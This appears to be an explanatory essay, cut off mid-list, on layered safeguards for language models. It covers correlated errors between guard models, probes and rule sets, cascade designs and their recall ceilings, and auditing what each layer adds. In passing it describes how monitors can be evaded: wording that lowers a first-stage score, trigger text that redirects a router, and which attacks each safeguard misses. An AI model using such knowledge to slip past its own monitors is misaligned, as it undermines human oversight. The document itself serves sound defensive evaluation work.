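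Choosing a guard from another model family may help less than a company expects. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models would both accept the same false statement, using a probe to read each model's judgment from its activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. How often both models err depends on each model's error rate as well as on how closely their errors match, so a more accurate guard from the same family can be the better choice.

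Pairing a model with a different kind of check can reduce overlap more than adding a second model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Two language models each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, but would have missed only 1.1% if their errors were independent. One of these models combined with a set of 174 text-matching rules missed 1.3%, almost exactly what independence would predict for that pair. The test included no attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them.

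Some requests are hard for every check to judge, and researchers disagree about how much of the overlap this explains. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap between language-model judges to difficulty, depending on the measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a stack of seven safeguards and found that difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the guard model.

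*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on judging how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Item difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. However, the test measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and items that people find easy may still be hard for language models.

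### When a redundant catch still has value

Karne's monitors judged requests before the model had answered, so the results don't apply directly to output classifiers. A softly worded request can produce an explicit answer, and a classifier that reads the answer may catch what the prompt monitors missed. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard can also judge answers, but Karne did not test them that way. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the output check examined answers to harmful prompts and let most of them through. However, it used the same system as the input check, so this is weak evidence about output classifiers in general.

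A probe can also predict how the model will behave instead of how harmful the request is. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, trained one probe to recognize harmful requests and another to predict unsafe answers, both from activations at the end of the prompt. For one request for a graphic depiction of violence, which the model safely refused, the harmful-request probe gave a score of 0.998 and the unsafe-answer probe gave 0.069.

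On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe for unsafe answers separated harmful requests that got unsafe answers from those that got safe ones with an AUROC of 0.973. This suggests the activations contain information that Karne's probes, which were trained to recognize harmful prompts, did not use. But Li and colleagues did not test requests reworded at several levels of explicitness, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall at a strict threshold.

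Flagging a request that the model would refuse can still help a company identify an abusive account, for instance by adding to a strike counter. A monitor can also catch a jailbreak that the model fails to refuse. Karne cites earlier research in which jailbreaks suppressed a model's refusals, but the harm signal inside the model often stayed high.

Catches that are redundant with one model can become necessary if a company switches to another. Llama Guard 3 flags the same roughly 95 indirect requests whichever model it protects. Gemma would have answered 14 of them, and Qwen3-32B would have answered about 44, based on the ratio Karne reports for that model. If a company switched from Gemma to Qwen3-32B, the guard would therefore stop the model from answering about three times as many harmful requests.

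## When a cheap first stage decides what later checks see

A model's refusals make a monitor redundant by stopping requests that the monitor would also have stopped. An escalation cascade can make a later check useless in a more dangerous way, because if the first stage clears a harmful request, the later check never examines it.

Companies take this risk to save money. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of a service. A cascade uses a cheap first stage, often a probe, to score each request. Only requests that score above a threshold go to the expensive second stage, usually a language model, which clears or blocks them.

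### The ceiling on recall

In this design, both stages must flag a request before the service blocks it. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 0.90 and the second has a recall of 0.99. If their errors are independent, the cascade's recall is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 0.90, because a tenth of the harmful requests would never reach it.

The ceiling holds even if the errors are not independent. The cascade catches 89% of harmful requests if the two stages miss entirely different ones, and 90% if the first stage also misses everything the second misses. A company that wants to catch more has to improve the first stage or lower its threshold. Raising the first stage's recall to 0.97 would raise the cascade's to about 0.96 with the same second stage.

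The second stage can still remove false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of tools that use language models to look for security flaws, gives an example in which 5% of suspected flaws are real. The first check flags 90% of the real flaws and 30% of the others, so only 14% of what it flags is real. A second check that flags 85% of the real flaws passed to it and 10% of the others raises that share to 57%. But the two checks together find only 76.5% of the real flaws, compared with 90% for the first check alone.

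### Confirmation and screening

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, distinguish two ways to escalate requests to a second stage. Under confirmation, the service escalates what the first stage flags and blocks a request only if both stages flag it. Under screening, it escalates what the first stage clears and blocks a request if either stage flags it. Screening is therefore a block-if-any chain, in which the second stage can catch what the first one missed.

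The table compares the designs on 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless requests. The figures are invented. The first stage flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, the second flags 99% and 1%, and their errors are independent.

| Design | Requests the second stage examines | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 0 | 900 | 9,900 |
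| Second stage alone | 100,000 | 990 | 990 |
| Confirmation | 10,800 | 891 | 99 |
| Screening | 89,200 | 999 | 10,791 |

Confirmation takes little compute and blocks few harmless requests, but it misses more harmful ones than either stage alone. Screening misses almost no harmful requests, but it reduces the second stage's work by only about a tenth and still blocks every harmless request that the first stage flags by mistake.

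Evaluators can easily credit a cascade with the advantages of both designs by mistake. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues describe an earlier cascade implementation that counted a detection whenever either stage flagged a request, as in screening, but counted second-stage checks only for requests the first stage had flagged, as in confirmation. With the figures above, that method would give 999 harmful requests blocked with 10,800 second-stage checks. No arrangement of these two stages achieves that, because the second stage can't catch a request it hasn't examined. The implementation also calculated the second stage's catch rate without using that stage's verdicts, and the result could be negative.

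Zhang, Qiu and colleagues then measured both designs correctly on requests that pair a photograph with a question. Asking how to serve a dish, for example, is harmful if the photograph shows spoiled food. The first stage was a probe on the model's activations. The second ran the model again with safety instructions and applied another probe to the result. These are the results for SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small model that accepts images and text, on two test sets:

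| Design | VSCBench: recall | VSCBench: false positives | MSSBench: recall | MSSBench: false positives | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First probe alone | 34.9% | 2.4% | 40.3% | 6.7% | 0.2 ms |
| Confirmation | 4.2% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 44–63 ms |
| Screening | 20.6% | 3.6% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 202–203 ms |
| Second pass alone | 10.1% | 5.4% | 26.0% | 3.3% | 223 ms |

Screening has lower recall here than the first probe alone. That could not happen if the probe had kept the same threshold, but the researchers chose new thresholds for each cascade to keep its false-positive rate within 5% on a separate set of examples. The two stages had to share one false-positive limit, as Karne's pairs of monitors did. Across the models and test sets, screening sent more than 90% of requests to the second stage, so it saved little time.

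On VSCBench, the probe alone caught more harmful requests than either cascade and was hundreds of times faster. The comparison on MSSBench is less clear because the probe also flagged more harmless requests. Confirmation flagged no harmless requests in either test, so looser thresholds might have helped it catch some of the harmful requests it missed.

### Why the first stage can be less strict

A first stage that refuses requests by itself needs a high threshold, because every false alarm denies a user an answer. If it only escalates requests to a later check, which Anthropic compares to referring a case to a manager, the company can lower the threshold until the first stage flags nearly all harmful requests. This raises the maximum recall of the whole cascade.

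Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ reports a shadow-mode test in which the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, 110 times the 0.05% that the full system flagged for refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues had used a loose threshold in an earlier cascade, whose first stage was a small language model. They set the threshold so that the model flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They note that OpenAI has used an even broader first stage, which checks only whether the content is related to biology. A filter can do this without recognizing an attack, but it has to escalate many ordinary biology questions.

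The table shows how Anthropic's design changed. An exchange classifier reads the user's request and the model's answer together. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about dangerous weapons.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
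| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system needs about one fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Part of this saving comes from Anthropic's switch to a newer classifier that needs a third of the computation to run. The cascade accounts for the rest, roughly 14-fold, by running that classifier on few exchanges and replacing the small language model with a probe. The small model had accounted for about 77% of the first cascade's computation because it examined all the traffic. A probe needs almost none by comparison, since it reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed.

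The evidence that the final system is also harder to attack is weaker. At the single exchange classifier's rate, testers would have found about two high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. The testers also worked under different reward schemes, and the systems protected different models. The results suggest that Anthropic reduced compute use without an obvious loss of protection, but they don't establish that protection improved.

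This cascade's final verdict averages the two scores, so unlike in simple confirmation, a confident probe can outweigh a doubtful classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the classifier were less closely correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. On a stored set of attacks, the combination caught more than the second-stage classifier did alone and used about one hundredth of the compute.

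That result is consistent with the ceiling, which depends on how many attacks score above the loose escalation threshold. That number can be higher than the number the classifier would catch alone, because it would then need a stricter threshold.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Google DeepMind's researchers tested a cascade in which the first stage can both clear and block requests. Its purpose was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe reads Flash's activations, and a separate call to a language model, which can also be Flash, acts as the second stage:

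1. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the cascade clears the prompt.
2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the cascade flags the prompt.
3. If the score is in between, the language model decides.

The cascade still misses any attack that scores below the lower threshold. But it can now catch some attacks that the language model would miss, because the probe can flag the highest-scoring prompts on its own. This is useful when the two make different mistakes. When Kramár and colleagues tested them separately, the probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. On a collection of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

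To choose the thresholds, the researchers started by sending every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide more of the lowest- and highest-scoring prompts, at each step expanding from whichever end added the least error per call saved. They considered switching randomly between two pairs of thresholds to meet an exact budget, but an attacker could then resend a prompt until the more lenient pair was applied.

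The researchers report that the best setting sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so it is not the share of prompts misjudged. It can be low even when many attacks are missed, such as the 42% of rewritten attacks.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. That doesn't quite match sending 8% of prompts to Flash, which would cost about one twelfth as much as Flash alone if every prompt cost the same. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which is closer. The one-fiftieth figure may also describe a cheaper setting than the one with the lowest error, but the saving is large in any case.

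The improvement in accuracy is much less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap at most settings, and the researchers caution against relying much on the apparent ranking. Flash's interval reflects the limited number of test prompts, while the probe's reflects chance variation in training, because the researchers trained 100 versions and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. The cascade's interval is nearly as wide as the probe's, since the probe decides most cases. The researchers also compared thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best setting look better than it would on new prompts.

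Escalating more prompts to Flash beyond the best setting increased the error, which means that Flash was overturning more correct verdicts than wrong ones. More escalation did help in the cascade described in *GLiNER Guard* (2026), where a classifier with 147 million parameters passes uncertain cases to a guard model with 8 billion. *GLiNER Guard* reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful. F1 on prompts rose from 77.4 to 81.1 when the share escalated increased from 43% to 62%, and F1 on responses rose from 65.0 to 70.2 when the share escalated increased from 35% to 58%. The right amount of escalation depends on how much better the second stage is than the first on the cases it would receive.

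### A gate that switched off the defense

A first stage can also decide whether a request gets any protection at all. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defense first built around a risk gate. A classifier scored each prompt, and the system protected only the prompts it flagged. One protection paraphrased the prompt. The other, spotlighting, put markers around the user's text and told the model to treat it as data instead of instructions. The gate was meant to spare harmless requests the side effects of these protections.

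The researchers tested the system on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The gate cleared 116 of them and sent them to the model with no defense. These requests made up 39% of the test but 73% of the successful attacks, so a cleared request was about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one. Part of that difference may have existed without the gate. Karne's results suggest that wording a classifier rates as mild also makes a model more likely to answer, so a gate can remove protection from the requests most likely to succeed.

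Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate and hardened every prompt with spotlighting and a reminder of the model's safety obligations. They also had the model review each answer before releasing it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when each request was tried once.

| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Paraphrasing and spotlighting, flagged prompts only | 26.3% | 14.7% |
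| Spotlighting, every prompt | 20.3% | 7.0% |
| Spotlighting and reminder, every prompt | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Spotlighting, reminder and answer review | 9.7% | 4.0% |

Spotlighting alone worked better on every prompt than the gated system with two protections, although the difference on Qwen is small enough to be due to chance. The last decrease in the table comes from the answer review, not from removing the gate.

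Protecting every prompt also led the models to refuse more harmless prompts, which the gate was meant to avoid. With the final defense, Qwen refused 19.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 9.6%, and Llama refused 25.6%, up from 8.0%. Most of these refusals came from the changes to the prompt, and few from the answer review. XSTest prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the increase on ordinary traffic would probably be smaller. A company with a good second check could avoid some of these refusals by loosening the gate instead of removing it, but it would have to accept whatever the gate still missed.

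Attackers can also target the first stage. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, cite earlier work in which attackers added trigger text to a request to change which model a routing system chose, which could get them past safety guardrails. A cascade has the same weakness if an attacker can find wording that lowers the first stage's score, because the attacker no longer has to defeat the second stage.

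### Two warning signs

A first stage that escalates almost nothing is a warning sign, because later checks then add little protection. Bhatti and Vaddina found a similar problem in systems that choose which model answers each request. In 91% of cases with two models, the trained router sent every test request to the one a company would have picked from the training data without a router.

A low escalation rate can also be correct, because most traffic is harmless. Anthropic's 5.5% and Google DeepMind's 8% are not targets for other services, whose traffic and thresholds differ. A company can test its first stage by sending it known harmful requests and counting how many it escalates. The company can also run the second stage on a sample of the requests the first stage cleared, which is one way to measure what a layer adds.

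The other sign is that the second stage almost never overrules the first. In Anthropic's cascade, the second check let through about 99% of escalated exchanges. If a second stage instead blocks nearly everything it receives, the first stage's threshold may be so strict that it escalates only obvious cases, or the second stage may be repeating the first stage's mistakes. *Agentic Security* models these repeated mistakes by varying how often the second check copies the first one's errors. When it copies all of them, the cascade performs no better than its first stage. The survey recommends a second check from a different provider, one that uses different evidence, or a fixed rule, because two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs.

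Reviewers can tell the two explanations apart by reading a sample of the blocked requests. If many are harmless, the second stage is approving the first stage's false alarms. If nearly all are harmful, the company can lower the first stage's threshold and see whether the second stage finds more harmful requests among the extra ones it receives.

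## Why the number of layers says little about protection

A chain avoids a cascade's main weakness because every check sees whatever the earlier ones didn't block. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) notes that developers are adopting defense in depth, another name for layered defense, and describes the combination of safeguards as stronger overall protection. How much stronger depends on which requests each layer misses, so it can't be determined from the number of layers alone. An added check may not cut the number of harmful requests that get through by a large factor.

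### Multiplying the miss rates

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, or 1 minus its recall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind the usual confidence in layers. If the layers fail independently, the share of harmful requests that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each miss a tenth would let through one harmful request in 1,000, and a fourth would reduce that to one in 10,000.

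In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful prompts, checks A, B and C have miss rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If their misses were independent, the chain would let through about 24 prompts (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024). It lets through 140, nearly six times as many, because the prompts that A and B miss are unusually hard for C. Check C misses 40% of all the prompts, but 93% of those that get past both A and B (140 of 150).

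For two layers that judge the same requests, an exact formula gives the joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the layers' misses. To derive the formula, we assign each request a 1 for each layer that misses it and a 0 for each layer that catches it. The product of the two numbers is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. That average equals the product of the two miss rates, p₁p₂, plus the covariance. The covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

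Of the 1,000 prompts, 150 get past both check A and check B, a joint miss rate of 0.15. If the two checks' misses were independent, the joint rate would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The difference is 0.09, and the square root in the formula is about 0.183, so r is 0.09 / 0.183, or about 0.49.

A correlation of 0.49 is stronger than it may sound, because r cannot reach 1 when the miss rates differ. For A and B the highest possible value is about 0.76. At that maximum, A would miss everything B misses, and the pair would let through 20% of the prompts, the same as B alone. The actual rate of 15% is almost two-thirds of the way from independence (6%) to complete overlap (20%). With three or more layers, a company has to count the requests all of them miss, because the correlations between pairs don't determine that number.

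### Shared mistakes in separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting system takes the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

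Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing their work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

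At least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on the statistics Knight and Leveson report, independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found occurred in two or more programs, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Separating the programmers prevented copying but not shared mistakes, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

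The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that some of them misdescribed it.

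Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many programs made the same error. They used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

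Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average group of three failed 131. But one bad program accounted for more than half of single-program failures, and the other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. Voting didn't help when two programs in a group shared an error, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail, because the failures are too rare to count. But AI safety layers often miss several percent of harmful requests, so companies can directly measure how much the layers' misses overlap with a test of a few thousand prompts.

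### How difficulty creates overlap

Two layers can miss the same attacks even if neither affects the other. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) explains why with a model of two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. Each detector has some probability of missing each possible attack. The model assumes that for any one attack, the two detectors fail independently. Across all attacks, the joint miss rate is then the product of the average miss rates plus the covariance of the miss probabilities. If the attacks that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive, and the joint miss rate is higher than the product of the average miss rates.

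The invented figures below show the effect for three detectors when 80% of attacks are ordinary and 20% are unusual.

| Detectors | Ordinary attacks missed | Unusual attacks missed | All attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 2% | 42% | 10% |
| Y alone | 2% | 42% | 10% |
| Z alone | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| X and Y | 0.04% | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| X and Z | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

If their misses were independent, detectors X and Y together would miss 1% of attacks, but they miss 3.6%. Detector Z has the highest miss rate by itself, yet it complements X better than Y does because it catches most of the unusual attacks. X and Z together miss 0.7%, compared with the 1.3% expected under independence. A company that bought the two detectors with the lowest individual miss rates would choose X and Y, even though X and Z together miss fewer attacks.

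Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack. If two programs each failed once in 1,000 uses and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of such independence are rarely if ever correct, but that real systems built from several different programs were still much more reliable on average than the individual programs.

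### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the overlap in their seven-layer stack on two older open models: Vicuna-7B, which is easy to attack, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. For each safeguard they attacked the model with the same 100 harmful requests and repeated the attack three times with different random choices. The safeguards ran in this order:

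1. A likelihood filter blocks text to which the protected model assigns a very low probability.
2. An anomaly filter blocks text with unusual surface statistics, without using a model.
3. A probe reads activations from the middle of the model.
4. A second probe reads activations from an early part of the model.
5. A guard model with 8 billion parameters judges both the prompt and the answer.
6. A refusal prompt adds text that makes the model more likely to refuse.
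7. A perturbation check has the model answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt, and returns a refusal or an answer depending on which was more common.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is how often the same harmful request succeeds against both of two safeguards when each faces its own attack. The second is how often both safeguards miss the same prompt, which is the overlap in the formula above. The third is how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

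When each safeguard faced its own attack, the results for different safeguards were strongly correlated. On Vicuna, the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also had an average correlation of 0.62. The correlations between safeguards therefore don't show that any two share a particular weakness. Much of the correlation exists because some harmful requests are more likely to get answered than others.

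To find out whether safeguards miss the same prompts, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts from one round. The last column shows how often the attacker got a harmful answer.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Unprotected model's answer returned | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Anomaly filter | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
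| Middle probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Early probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation check | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |

Four of the seven safeguards almost always returned exactly what the unprotected model would have written. The likelihood filter and the early probe have a correlation of 1 on these prompts only because neither had any effect. Comparing each safeguard with the unprotected model shows this, but comparing the safeguards only with each other would suggest that they share a blind spot.

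A layer can also block many prompts while adding little protection. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, yet the attacker got almost the same results as without it, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Karne's monitors likewise added little protection when they flagged requests that the model would have refused.

The researchers then attacked whole stacks of safeguards on Vicuna. The table compares the attack's success rate against each stack with its rate against the best single safeguard in that stack, and with a predicted rate. The prediction is the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against every safeguard in the stack when each was tested separately. Each measured rate comes from 300 attempts.

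| Stack | Attacks that succeeded | Best single member | Predicted from separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57.3% | 64.7% | 47.3% |
| Likelihood and anomaly filters | 72.3% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| Both probes | 74.7% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 75.7% | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Anomaly filter and perturbation check | 65.7% | 64.7% | 59.0% |

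Seven attacks got through the full stack and nine got through the guard model alone. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the other six safeguards might have added nothing to the guard model. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack without the guard model did better than its best member by about seven percentage points, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (51% to 62% for the stack and 59% to 70% for its best member). The labels are also uncertain by a similar amount. When one of the researchers relabeled a sample of the answers by hand, the estimated success rates for individual safeguards rose by up to six points.

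Every stack let through more attacks than the separate tests predicted, though the difference for the full stack was too small to mean much. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attacks could explain much of it. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests when the model had no protection, and the results of two such runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the two-layer formula, both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests. Separate tests of two layers that do nothing would therefore predict that 67% of attacks get past the pair, when the real figure is 74%. Whatever the cause, a company that combines separate test results in this way will probably overestimate its protection.

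On Llama-2, attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests even without safeguards, and none of 300 attempts got through the full stack. Without the guard model, 6.3% got through six layers, compared with a predicted 1.3%, while 5.3% got through the best single layer. The benefit of extra layers seen on Vicuna did not appear on Llama-2.

### Useless against one attack, complete against another

The likelihood filter looks worthless in the table of 800 prompts, but it blocked all 100 harmful requests when the researchers appended the same garbled string to each. It blocked no fluent attack prompts or harmful requests in plain English because they don't contain such improbable text.

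The effectiveness of other safeguards also varied greatly with the attack. The table shows how often attacks on Vicuna produced a harmful answer. The second fluent attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first, so its rates are lower overall, and only rates within the same column can be compared fairly.

| Safeguard | Garbled string | First fluent attack | Second fluent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
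| None | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation check | 5% | 65% | 19% |

The guard model stopped nearly all attempts with the first fluent attack, but 19% of attempts with the second got past it, close to the 22% that succeeded with no protection. The refusal prompt did nothing against the first attack and cut the second's success rate from 22% to 7%. A company that tested only with the first attack would have kept the guard model and might have removed the refusal prompt. Each safeguard was tested on separate runs of each attack, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the differences between the two safeguards are much larger.

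Average recall hides which attacks a filter stops. A likelihood filter that always stops garbled strings and never stops fluent attacks would have a recall of 33% if a third of a company's test attacks were garbled and the rest were fluent. That figure depends on the mix of attacks in the test, and attackers can change the mix at any time by switching to whatever the layers miss.

### The cost in refused harmless prompts

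Extra layers can block many harmless requests while stopping few additional attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the stack on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8% of them. The share left unanswered was 26% with only the guard model and 39% with only the refusal prompt.

All seven safeguards together let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. But they left 83% of harmless prompts unanswered, more than three times as many as the guard model did. On another 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly, the full system answered only two.

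The separate tests also underestimated how many harmless prompts the full stack would refuse. In those tests, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one safeguard. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 more. Random variation in the attacks can't explain the additional refusals, because the harmless prompts were the same every time. The refusal prompt and the perturbation check both change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither had caused alone.

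Some of the false alarms came from thresholds that didn't carry over to new text. The researchers set the probes to block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but at that setting the middle probe blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts. As with XSTest, both sets of harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals. Llama-2 couldn't serve as a comparison because it refused half of the counterparts without any safeguards and all of them with the full stack.

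### Counting layers by what they are worth

Yang proposes a way to express overlap as a number of layers: how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would let through as much as the real stack does? The formula is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For checks A, B and C, g is the cube root of 0.024, or about 0.288, and n = ln(0.14) / ln(0.288) ≈ 1.6. The company runs three checks and gets the protection of about one and a half independent ones. Complete overlap would give about 1.3, because the miss rates differ and the chain can never do worse than its best check.

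In Yang's test of checks on an AI agent's actions, any two language-model judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four were worth about 1.7. One judge plus a set of text-matching rules was worth 1.9 to 2.1. These figures count an action as missed if a check sent it to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same company.

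Three judges from one company together missed 32 of 560 dangerous actions. A fourth judge, from another company, blocked 13 of those 32. The rules blocked 28 of them, although on their own they were no more accurate than the fourth judge.

Improving a layer's score may not improve the stack. Yang tested an extra pack of rules for cloud services that cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Every combination of three judges already caught all the additional dangerous actions that the new rules caught, so the stack blocked nothing more.

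A value of n near 2 doesn't guarantee good protection, since an independent layer can still miss a great deal. On one of Yang's three test sets, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the standard rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. Yang's test also detected no correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but this doesn't establish that they fail independently. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the protection layers of AI agents fail independently enough for defense in depth to provide real assurance.

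### The case for several layers

Even correlated layers add protection if one catches something the others miss. In the 1,000-prompt example, B alone lets 200 harmful prompts through, and adding A reduces that to 150. If the layers failed independently, only 60 would get through, but stopping another 50 harmful prompts may still make the second check worthwhile. Companies also have few alternatives to using multiple layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single technique guarantees enough safety, so very high safety usually requires several.

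A layer can also be a backup. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report's reason for recommending layers in its summary of the report: "if one safeguard fails, other safeguards may still prevent harm." Tests in which every layer is working barely measure a backup's value. With all three checks working, C stops only ten prompts that A and B miss. If B crashes and the service keeps running, C stops 100 of the 300 prompts that get past A. If A and B both crash, C stops 600.

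A backup layer works only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the layers it backs up. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find websites by name. A fire or flood at one site leaves the other 12 running, and an attacker who had to guess a separate password for each server would need about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. But if all 13 ran software with the same hidden flaw, breaking into all of them would take little more work than breaking into the first.

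A second copy of the same guard model on another machine helps if the first machine crashes, but it will miss the same prompts as the first copy. A different kind of check can help in both cases, though only against the attacks it can detect. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the likelihood filter and the guard model each stopped every attack that used the garbled string, so a company could have removed either one without letting more of those attacks through. If the guard model failed, the filter would still stop all the garbled-string attacks, but nearly every fluent attack that works on the unprotected model would get past the filter.

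## Measuring what each layer adds

A company can't determine from ordinary logs whether a layer is redundant, so it has to give every layer the same requests and record each layer's verdict. Boggs and Stolfo proposed this approach for security products in *ALDR* (2011), noting that a product that tests well alone "may be completely redundant when deployed into an existing environment." They score a set of products by the share of attacks that at least one of them detects, and a new product by how much it raises that share.

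### An audit in six steps

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests, and have people label them without seeing the layers' verdicts.
2. Run every layer on every request, without stopping at the first block.
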